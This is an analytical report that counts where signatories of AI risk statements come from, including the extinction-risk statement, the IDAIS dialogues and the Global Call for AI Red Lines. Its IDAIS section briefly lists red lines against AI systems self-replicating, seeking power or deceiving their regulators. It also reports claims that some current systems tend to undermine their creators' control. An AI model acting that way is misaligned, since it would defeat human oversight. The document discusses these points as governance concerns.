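# Where the signatories of international AI risk statements and red lines calls come from

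## What the lists are and how signatories can be counted by country

Statements on AI risk are public texts in which scientists, public figures, organisations or governments warn of severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) or ask for limits on it. The best known is the extinction-risk statement of May 2023, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly, asks governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are never acceptable. Much of the authority of these texts comes from their signatories, and one criticism is that the signatories are a Western and Chinese elite. Checking this requires knowing which countries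 they come from, which the lists seldom give.

### Four kinds of list

Some organisers choose their signatories. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, produce statements of this kind, and scientists who sign one personally commit to its proposals. Signatories of the extinction-risk statement commit to much less. They agree that the risk deserves priority, but not to any proposal about what anyone should do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the statement's brevity by saying that people might object to small details in a longer text, as Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The list of signatories is also only partly made up of invited people. The center confirmed names by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement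 Press Release* (2023), but the statement's page also has a sign-up form.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society organise the Global Call. They invite people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to apply through a form, and they review each submission before publishing it. Signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but do not commit themselves to any particular red line. The organisers give examples without endorsing any, and say their explanations may not capture every signatory's views.

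Anyone can sign an open petition. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter with a few advisers, and the other signatories first learned of the text when they were asked to sign it. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with signatories, most of them early ones, found that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," said Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. A signature is therefore probably evidence of no more than rough sympathy with a petition.

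Governments sign declarations on behalf of states. Leaders of six countries, including Bahrain, signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 alongside AI companies and civil society groups, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Dutch government classes the text as a diplomatic statement in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), so a signature is a political promise without the force of a treaty. The promises include shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

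A prime minister who signs the Paris Call and a student who signs the pause letter are doing different things, so a combined total would have no clear meaning. Each list therefore needs its own count.

### What counts as the Global South

"Global South" has no agreed definition. This report uses it for the developing economies in the *Country classification* of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which are broadly Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea) and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). UNCTAD also uses "global South" for developing economies in its *Trade and Development Report 2024* (2024). Taken literally, the term would mean the 32 countries below the equator, as a commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) points out, but people often use it as shorthand for a global majority, and most people live north of the equator.

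The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, criticizes the equation as a convenient way for analysts to conflate two things, because the Global South is also a political idea, united by discontent with an order that the United States and its allies largely underpin. The equation is still useful for counting because it relies on a public list of economies drawn up for other purposes, so whoever does the counting cannot shift the boundary after seeing the names.

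It gives some odd results, because the boundary follows geography and states' own choices, not income. Georgia, Armenia and Kazakhstan are developing economies in UNCTAD's *Classification Update* (2025), so a chemist at the Georgian Technical University who signed the extinction-risk statement counts as a signatory from the Global South, while a signatory from Moscow or Belgrade does not. The same update abolished UNCTAD's subgroups for high-, middle- and low-income developing economies. Qatar is therefore in the same group as Eritrea, which the World Bank (2026) classes as low-income.

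China is the hardest country to classify, so it always has its own count. UNCTAD classes it as developing, and Beijing hosts a Global South Research Center, whose council first met in March 2025 (Moreno, *First meeting of the Council of the Global South Research Center*, 2025). But the claim being tested is that Westerners and Chinese dominate the lists. If China counted as Global South, a list with thirty names from Beijing and none from Africa or Latin America would look well balanced. There is precedent for a separate count in UNCTAD (2018), which maintained a group called "Developing economies excluding China", and in UNCTAD's 2024 report, which names China, the United States and the European Union as the three major powers of the world economy. Hong Kong and Macao are included in China's count. Taiwan, which UNCTAD lists as a province of China, is counted separately and excluded from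 the Global South totals.

The group still includes some rich or Western-aligned members, so the narrow count leaves out the Gulf states, Singapore and Türkiye, while the wide count includes them. *Country groupings*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists Singapore among the advanced economies. The case for leaving out the others is weaker, since the BIS classes them as emerging. It rests on the Gulf's energy wealth and on Türkiye's membership of NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. This is a judgement and not a perfectly consistent one, since Chile is also in the OECD but stays in both counts. Giving both figures shows how much the result depends on that judgement.

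### The counting rule

The rule has six steps.

1. Take a dated copy of the list and count each person or organisation once. The Global Call's page, for instance, shows the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication twice.
2. Read the listed affiliation, which is the employer, office or organisation printed beside the name, and take the country where that body has its seat. If the entry names a particular branch, take the country of the branch.
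3. Assign present and former officials to the state they served, wherever they work now. Eugenio Vargas Garcia, a diplomat at Brazil's consulate in San Francisco, counts for Brazil.
4. If the affiliations of someone who held no state office point to different countries, take the organisation that the person runs. If there is none, take the first affiliation listed.
5. Put staff of intergovernmental bodies, such as the OECD or the physics laboratory CERN, in an international group. Leave an entry unassigned if it identifies no institution.
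6. Record nationality as a second reading, and only where a public source gives it. A surname is not evidence.

Affiliation comes first partly because the lists include it. It also suits the charge, which is about an elite, since a post at a leading university or company is a large part of what makes somebody a member of one. But the rule misses the diaspora. For example, James Manyika, a Google executive from Zimbabwe, counts for the United States.

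Assigning signatories to countries also requires looking up some institutions, since their names can mislead. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists the comedian Ramy Youssef with Cairo Cowboy, an American production company. North South University, the employer of another signatory, is in Dhaka. One entry gives a title, "Associate Professor", but no institution, so it stays unassigned.

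### Four hard cases

Luis Videgaray signed the extinction-risk statement as a senior lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former Mexican minister. Step 3 counts him under Mexico, though his current employer alone would place him under the United States. This seems right for someone whose public standing comes from holding office in Mexico. But it raises the Global South total, and a critic could fairly reply that a former minister who teaches at MIT is exactly the sort of person the charge is about.

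Jason Hickey is listed as "Head of Google Research Accra" and counts for Ghana because the entry names the branch. But Google is a Californian company and the entry doesn't indicate Hickey's nationality, so it is very weak evidence of whether Ghanaian researchers endorsed the statement.

Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace laureate who signed the Global Call, has two affiliations. The first is a professorship of practice at Columbia University in New York, and the second is the leadership of Rappler, a news site in Manila that Ressa co-founded. Step 4 gives the Philippines because Ressa runs Rappler, whereas always taking the first affiliation would give the United States. Nationality does not settle the matter, since Ressa is a citizen of both countries.

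The rule has the opposite effect for Karim Beguir, who appears on the extinction-risk list as co-founder and chief executive of InstaDeep. The company began in Tunis but now has its headquarters in London, so he counts for the United Kingdom. Under the second reading, he counts for Tunisia.

Three of the four are counted in the Global South, and a reasonable person could classify any of them differently. On a list with few names from the Global South, a handful of such entries can change the share noticeably, so small differences between lists deserve little weight.

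### What the lists cannot show

Few organisers publish signatories' countries. The extinction-risk list gives each signatory's name, a label such as "AI Scientists" and usually an affiliation. The Global Call gives names, titles and institutions. The country counts in later sections are original tallies made with the rule above, unless the text names a source.

The lists also change, and entries can go out of date. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories to the extinction-risk statement on the day of its release, and a copy from October 2024 is much longer. That copy still lists Jan Leike as leading a team at OpenAI, which Leike had left in May 2024. Published totals for petitions can also differ. The Future of Life Institute's page for its *Statement on Superintelligence* has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from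 a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a list of open letters from the Future of Life Institute shows 134,015 for the same text. The two figures presumably date from different days.

Stored copies can be incomplete, and the names they leave out are not a random sample. A January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* shows only fifty names, none with a listed affiliation in the Global South. In a longer copy from 2024, the first person with such an affiliation is the former Nepalese prime minister Baburam Bhattarai, who is fiftieth, about where the short copy ends. Organisers tend to put their most famous names at the top, so a count from the short copy would seem to support the charge of elitism partly because the list is cut off. The longer copy ends in a "Show More" button, so it may be incomplete too.

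False names are mostly a problem for open petitions. The Future of Life Institute admitted that some people had maliciously added others' names to the pause letter before its planned release. The institute now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It calls signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared their support. These checks help establish whether a person signed, but not where they live.

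The most serious gap in the lists is information about people who did not sign. No organiser publishes a list of those who were invited and declined. Sometimes an absence is conspicuous enough to attract comment. The Center for AI Safety noted in 2023 that no leaders from Meta had signed, and the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence from a call by leaders of more than twenty countries. Missing states are easy to identify because everyone knows which states exist, but nobody can list all the computer scientists in Lagos or Dhaka whom an organiser might have approached. A low share of signatories from the Global South could mean that organisers did not ask people there, that those people refused, or that the text never reached them. Each explanation would lead to a quite different conclusion about whose project the statement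 is.

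## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The 2023 statement on extinction risk is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble is more than twice as long. According to the preamble, the organisers wanted the signatures to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures take AI's most severe risks seriously.

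### Verification and labels

The form on the Center for AI Safety's page for the statement has fields for a full name, work email address, title and affiliation, according to a 2024 printout. The person then has to verify the email address through a message from the center. At the launch, the center also accepted personal contact as confirmation.

Asking signatories for a work email address helps with counting them by country, because a university account is some evidence that the person works there. It probably also favours people whose work address is easy to check, such as a professor in Campinas, over people who may not have one, such as a volunteer campaigner in Lagos.

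Almost every name carries one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". In the copy of 4 October 2024, about 310 of 689 people have the first label, two have neither, and the rest have the second. The form includes a box for "I am an AI scientist", so the label may often start as the signatory's own description. It is also applied loosely. A director of marketing science at Meta is listed as an AI scientist, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, are listed as other notable figures. The labels are a poor guide to how much of the field signed.

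### How the organisers gathered names

David Krueger, then an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to a post by Dan Hendrycks that KION reported. The organisers showed the text to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached several major AI companies, Roose reported, and some of their employees signed. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* credits the center with convincing major industry players to voice their concerns in public. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed such worries only in private.

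None of these accounts mentions an effort to recruit by region. A text passed from colleague to colleague will mostly reach people already connected to the first signatories, and the list roughly fits that pattern. The October 2024 list has fifteen people from the University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor, and eleven from all of Latin America. This is only suggestive, since Toronto is also a major centre of AI research and would have many signatories on any list of this kind.

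The launch material gives some idea of whom the organisers wanted to impress. DW reported that they timed the release to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden. The press release from the Center for AI Safety cites a poll of Americans as evidence of public concern. Its list of notable signatories includes "AI professors from Chinese universities", the only group it identifies by country. It mentions nobody from the Global South. The organisers evidently thought that Chinese names made the coalition look broader. They may not have thought about the rest of the developing world, or they may have had no signatories there whom they considered famous enough to mention.

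### The count

The figures below use the counting rule described earlier and come from three stored copies of the page, the earliest from the day after the launch.

| Listed affiliation | 31 May 2023 | 4 October 2024 | January 2026 (short copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Developing Asia, without China, Singapore and Taiwan | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Africa | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| **Global South, narrow count** | **18 (4.8%)** | **27 (3.9%)** | **0** |
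| Global South, wide count | 18 (4.8%) | 28 (4.1%) | 0 |
| China, with Hong Kong | 6 (1.6%) | 12 (1.7%) | 5 (10%) |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All other entries | 350 | 647 | 44 |
| Total | 376 | 689 | 50 |

In the longest copy of the list, about one signatory in 25 has an affiliation in the Global South. The wide count adds only Harold Soh of the National University of Singapore, because no signatory works in the Gulf states or Türkiye. China has twelve signatories, fewer than half as many as the Global South, and three of them are at universities in Hong Kong.

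The 27 people are from fourteen countries, and almost half are from Brazil (six), South Africa (four) or India (three). Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines have two each. Bangladesh, Chile, Georgia, Ghana, Nepal, Pakistan, Uganda and Vietnam have one each. Nobody is from Indonesia, Nigeria or any Arab country.

Several of these assignments are debatable, but the alternatives don't change the totals much. A stricter count could drop Luis Videgaray (the former Mexican minister at MIT), Jason Hickey of Google's Accra office and the chemist in Georgia, leaving 24 names, or 3.5%. A more generous one could add Marcelo Camara, Microsoft's chief security adviser for Latin America, whose entry names a region but no country, to the wide count, giving 29 names, or 4.2%. It is also unclear where a few small companies, such as Genic AI, are based, and they are counted among the other entries.

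It is harder to allow for any names behind the "Show More" button in the October 2024 copy from the Center for AI Safety. Signatories from the Global South are most common towards the end of the list, as the next part shows, so any missing names could well raise their share. If the list had a hundred more names and a tenth of them were from the Global South, the narrow share would rise to about 4.7%.

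The list became slightly less diverse as it grew. It gained a net 313 names between the two longer copies, and only nine of the additions, about 3%, were from the Global South. The number of Chinese signatories doubled over the same period, though from a very low base. Names can also come off the list. Des Browne, a member of the British House of Lords, is in the 2023 copy but not the later one.

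### The order of names

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio come first on the list, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing is ninth in the 2024 copy, and four more people with posts in China are among the first nineteen. One of those four is Alvin Wang Graylin, the China president of the Taiwanese company HTC. He counts toward China because his entry names HTC's China branch.

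Baburam Bhattarai, the former prime minister of Nepal, is 50th on the list, and the next signatories from the Global South are Videgaray, in 84th place, and Hickey, in 251st. Nine of the first 500 signatories are from the Global South, compared with 18 of the last 189, a share about five times as high.

The difference was larger at the launch. Zhang was seventh in the list on the Center for AI Safety's page on 31 May 2023. The first signatory from the Global South, Norman Swazo, a philosopher at North South University in Dhaka, was 224th. Bhattarai was not yet listed.

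One possible explanation is that the organisers sought out most of the people near the top, while many of those near the end heard about the statement and filled in the form. This is a guess, because the page does not show how each signatory came to sign. It would fit the mix of people at the end, who include a professor of art at Wright State University in Ohio and a palliative care consultant in Coventry. If it is right, people in the Global South were more likely to find the statement themselves than to be invited to sign it.

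The order of the names matters because few people read all 689. DW's report named the first five in order and then some celebrities, including the singer Grimes. In the 2024 printout, about 190 names appear above the "Show More" button. Seven of these people have posts in China, and two, Bhattarai and Videgaray, count as Global South signatories.

The short copy of the Center for AI Safety page from January 2026 lists only fifty people. The first 49 are in the same order as in October 2024, and the last is Hendrycks, who was 191st then. Of the fifty, 38 have affiliations in the United States or the United Kingdom, five in China, three in Canada, and one each in Austria, France, Russia and Taiwan. Chinese signatories are a very small group on the full list, but their high positions distinguish them from signatories elsewhere in the developing world.

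### Who signed from the Global South

Twenty-one of the 27 are academics. Some specialise in AI or related fields, such as Benjamin Rosman at the University of the Witwatersrand, Fabio González at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia, Alexandre Xavier Falcão at UNICAMP in Brazil and Hema Murthy, a retired professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Others work in quite different fields. Tulio de Oliveira is a professor of data science and bioinformatics at Stellenbosch University, Vernon Louw heads clinical haematology at the University of Cape Town, and Amanda du Preez teaches in the School of the Arts at the University of Pretoria. Ten of the 27 are labelled "AI Scientists", a somewhat lower proportion than on the list as a whole.

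Three are current or former officials: Bhattarai, Videgaray and the Brazilian diplomat Eugenio Vargas Garcia. Another three are in business: Hickey; Alakh Pandey, who founded the Indian education company Physics Wallah; and Andre Fernando De Almeida, who runs the Brazilian company Dom Rock.

All six joined after the launch. The eighteen signatories from the Global South in the 2023 copy were all academics, so the later additions brought in some people with political or commercial standing, but very few people overall.

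The six African names are weaker evidence of participation across the continent than their number suggests. Four of the signatories are at South African universities, which include some of the richest and best connected in Africa. Of the other two, Hickey works for an American company, and Hugh Cameron is a visiting professor at Makerere University in Uganda.

None of the 27 leads a civil society organisation. The list includes people from non-profits elsewhere, but many work on AI risk or fund such work. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with a large programme on AI risk, has five people on the list, compared with three from India. The Future Society, which later helped to organise the Global Call, has four. Peter Prove of the World Council of Churches is one exception, but no trade union official from any country signed.

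The 27 signatories from the Global South are a small group, and they resemble the rest of the list. Most are professors, and several of the others have ties to American companies or universities. Their signatures are therefore consistent with the view that the statement represents an elite.

### Companies and universities in the United States and Britain

A much larger group comes from the companies that build AI. The October 2024 copy lists 86 people with posts at Google or its laboratory Google DeepMind, 29 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic. These 130 people make up 19% of the list. The count excludes Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora and is listed as a member of OpenAI's board. Google alone has more than three times as many signatories as the whole Global South. Adding Microsoft, Meta, xAI and smaller developers such as Stability AI brings the total to about 145, or 21%. Only two of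 them work at Meta, a research scientist and the director of marketing science.

Another 31% of the signatories, or roughly 215 people, come from American and British universities. The shares are approximate because a few people, such as Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic, belong to both groups. Together, the two groups make up just over half of the list.

The launch copy includes dozens of physicists, philosophers and lawyers, so Roose's description of the first signatories as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI is too narrow. DW's description of the list as mostly academics and businesspeople fits the count better. Some critics suspect that companies warn about extinction to advertise their products or to invite rules that suit them. That could apply to the fifth of signatories who work for AI developers, but a professor of astronomy has no obvious commercial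 interest in signing.

The large number of company staff does affect where the signatories come from, though. The companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, London and a few other rich cities, so an organiser who recruits through them will get signatories from those cities. A statement meant to show that the builders of AI were themselves worried was always going to have a strongly Western list.

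### What one sentence could attract

Because the statement was only 22 words long, competing chief executives could sign it alongside professors in Beijing and a former US assistant secretary of defence. The same people would probably not agree on a licensing regime or an export rule, let alone on what Hendrycks, speaking to Roose, called "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

The sentence gave many people nothing to support because, as DW pointed out, it does not specify the risks, the remedies or who should be responsible for them. In Stuff, a professor of AI favoured reducing any risk and respected many of the signatories, but objected that the wording was bound to cause alarm and described no tangible scenario. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that other critics were more concerned about present harms such as exploited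 labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes.

According to KION, Hendrycks replied to this kind of criticism that the statement did not stop anyone from addressing bias or misinformation. The press release also called it crucial to deal with harms that people already feel. This is a fair reply to the charge that the signatories do not care about such harms, but it is less useful for recruiting new signatories. An organisation that campaigns for data workers could agree that extinction would be bad and still see no reason to sign a text that does not mention them. The organisers of the Global Call later left the word "extinction" out of their text.

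Recruitment seems to explain the low share of signatories from the Global South better than wording does. Eighteen academics from twelve developing countries were on the list within a day of its release, with no sign of a campaign to reach them, so the wording must have been acceptable to some scholars there. Wording is a more plausible reason for the lack of campaigners, because trade unions and groups concerned with present harms are largely absent from the Western part of the list too. The counts alone cannot separate the effects of wording and recruitment. Doing so would require a differently worded text with the same method of recruitment, or the same sentence sent first to scientists in São Paulo, Nairobi and Jakarta.

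## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Western and Chinese scientists sign together

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, along with some governance experts, five times since October 2023. Participants talk for a few days and then sign a joint statement, so in practice people become signatories by being invited to the meeting rather than by filling in a web form.

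### Who convenes the dialogues

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit that researches AI safety, organised it with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

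The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, now runs the series. It started as a project of FAR.AI, which announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the forum had become an independent non-profit. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, though employees of Anthropic, ByteDance and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI have signed statements. It works with a different partner each time. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the second meeting, and the Berggruen Institute, a Californian think tank, co-hosted the third.

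The organisers do not appear to publish any criteria for invitations. The lists of signatories suggest that many of the invitations go to the founders and hosts. Three of the signatories in Beijing held posts at the Beijing Academy of AI, and five of those in Shanghai came from the two institutes that co-hosted the meeting there. Many people also sign more than once. The first four statements have 106 signatures from 58 people, six of whom signed all four. Not everyone who attends signs. The organisers name Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai, but he is not among the signatories.

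*International AI safety dialogues*, an outside guide to such meetings from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives some idea of how organisers think about whom to invite. It focuses on events with participants from "(at least) US and Chinese institutions". Under that definition, participants from those two countries are enough.

### The statements, from Ditchley to London

The first meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The organisers released the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its 19 signatories wanted governments to require registration of AI models above a certain capability level and independent audits of their developers. They also asked for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed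 them and all its copies. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full text.

The Ditchley signatories did not say what the red lines should be. The 24 people who signed the next statement, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, named five, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

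- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should copy or improve itself, or build a new system at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
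- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The signatories said the list was not exhaustive and planned to add to it at later meetings. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers. The Global Call's organisers later cited it as a precedent.

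The third meeting took place in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, and 31 people signed its statement. They described AI safety as a "global public good", meaning something that benefits every country and that no country can secure alone. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) lists their requests to states, including agreements on preparing for emergencies, a framework requiring developers to show that their systems are safe, and independent research on how to verify such claims. Former politicians joined the scientists for part of the meeting, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, who signed the statement.

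The Shanghai meeting on 22–25 July 2025 focused on AI deception. The 32 signatories said that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards. The call for verification goes further than the Beijing list, because a government can endorse a prohibition without letting anyone check that it complies.

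Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the latest meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The participants turned to misuse by criminals and terrorists. They expected that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement, which calls for testing before release, tighter access to the most dangerous models, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

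### Who signed, by country

The table applies the counting rule to the first four statements. For the first statement, it uses the affiliations that CHAI printed in 2023. For the other three, it uses those in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The table omits the London statement because Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders in its text.

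| Listed affiliation | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rest of Europe | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| International or unassigned | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Global South, narrow count** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Global South, wide count (all Singapore) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
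| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

Nobody on the four lists has an affiliation in Africa, Latin America, India or any other country in the narrow count. The only signatories from outside North America, Europe and China are two people from Singapore. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Beijing and Venice, and Ong Chen Hui, an official at the country's media and technology regulator, signed in Venice. China's other rich neighbours, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, have no signatories.

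Assigning a country to some signatories required judgement. Fu Ying and Dan Baer are listed without an affiliation, but both are former diplomats, so Fu counts for China and Baer for the United States. Gillian Hadfield counts for Canada on the first two lists, when she was still at the University of Toronto, and for the United States afterwards. Staff of the Safe AI Forum, who make up four of the eleven American names in Venice, count for the United States because FAR.AI is based there. FAR.AI's version of the lists has slightly higher totals for the first three meetings (20, 25 and 33), but the extra names are McGurk, Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song of Berkeley, so the result for the Global South is the same.

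China's share of the signatories depends a good deal on where the meeting is held. It was about half in Beijing and Shanghai, a third in Venice and a fifth at Ditchley. Even the Ditchley share is more than ten times China's share of the signatories of the extinction-risk statement.

In the narrow count, none of the 58 signatories is from the Global South. If its share were about 4%, as on the October 2024 copy of the extinction-risk list, there would be only two, so a zero would not be very surprising in a random sample of 58. But the organisers invite the signatories, and after four meetings they must have noticed who was missing. They may have invited people from India or Brazil who declined.

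CHAI's headline for the first statement accurately referred to scientists "from China and the West". The organisers' later announcements mostly use "global AI scientists" or "scientists from around the world", which fit the lists of signatories less well.

### The case for starting with the leading AI states

The organisers have not published a full defence of the format, but what they and the participants have written makes the outline of one fairly clear. The most dangerous systems will probably come from a few countries, and only the governments of those countries can inspect the developers or stop a training run. Each government will hesitate to impose limits if it expects a rival to race ahead. An agreement that leaves out the United States or China would therefore do little, however many other states joined it.

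After the Beijing meeting, Bengio said in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that "the leading countries in AI need to collaborate". The Ditchley signatories had already assigned responsibility to governments, "especially of leading AI nations". The London participants said the US, China and other jurisdictions with significant AI capabilities had a particular responsibility for coordination. The Safe AI Forum describes its aim in *Our mission* as collaboration "among key global actors". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but similarly warns that it needs both the US and China on board.

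The historical model is the Pugwash Conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article about the Venice meeting, credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The precedent supports the idea that scientists can help prepare agreements between rival governments. It is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and all its other members agree to forgo the weapons.

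It is hard to establish whether the dialogues have had a comparable effect. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang called the statements a "critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's. But Zhang is one of the dialogues' founders, and he does not name any law or policy in the remark.

### The objection that everyone else becomes a bystander

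If two powers and their scientists settle the rules first, other countries will have had no part in writing them. Those countries will live with the consequences of advanced AI as much as anyone, and some of the proposals would bind them directly. The Beijing signatories wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's domestic rules meet global standards, as judged by an international audit. Kenya and Indonesia would have to pass that audit, yet no one from either country signed the proposal. The London participants wanted to limit the most dangerous biological capabilities to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions. That may well be wise, but scientists in Dhaka would want to know who does the vetting.

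No prominent critic seems to have made this objection against the dialogues by name. The closest published version is a March 2026 declaration from a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of state and government, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). Its Chinese edition, The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), calls the question of who gains and who loses from AI a shared global challenge, not a contest among a few countries or companies. The group asks for a more inclusive dialogue, with an indispensable role for the UN, and for a definition of AI safety that covers social, political and economic effects. By that standard the five Beijing red lines are narrow. Mary Robinson, who signed in Venice, used to chair The Elders, so evidently not everyone sees the two positions as far apart.

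The organisers do not appear to have replied directly, but the statements contain the nearest thing to an answer. The Beijing signatories asked for institutions that would govern advanced AI "safely and inclusively" and share its benefits broadly. According to Noema, the Venice signatories accepted that governance must become truly global in the long run. The London participants asked governments to pay particular attention to regions where weak biosecurity creates vulnerabilities for everyone. These are real commitments, but poorer countries appear in them as future members, beneficiaries or weak points, with no part in writing the first draft.

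The argument about leading states also justifies bringing Americans and Chinese together better than it justifies the guest list. People from Ireland, Switzerland and Singapore have signed, and those countries do not build the most advanced AI either. The Shanghai list has 32 names, including three of the organiser's own staff and a doctoral student in Zurich. Adding two scientists from São Paulo and Bangalore would hardly have made the meeting unmanageable, even if frank conversation needs a small group and every extra country makes it harder.

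How much the order matters depends partly on how long the first stage lasts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. Other governments have some reason not to wait. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* covers a session where speakers, including Malaysia's digital minister, discussed what middle powers and multilateral bodies could do in the near term. Middle powers cannot halt a training run in California or Beijing, but they can build their own institutions and prepare a position for any later negotiation.

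## The Global Call for AI Red Lines: where its signatories come from

A small group of invited experts wrote the Beijing red lines of 2024. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, was meant for a wider group. Its organisers also wanted signatures from former presidents, Nobel laureates, campaigners and company staff, so its list of signatories better shows how far the demand for red lines has spread beyond AI researchers.

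The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a few short paragraphs long. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and may become increasingly hard to keep under meaningful human control. They also mention engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of people including children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. They want clear and verifiable red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", that apply equally to every provider of advanced AI.

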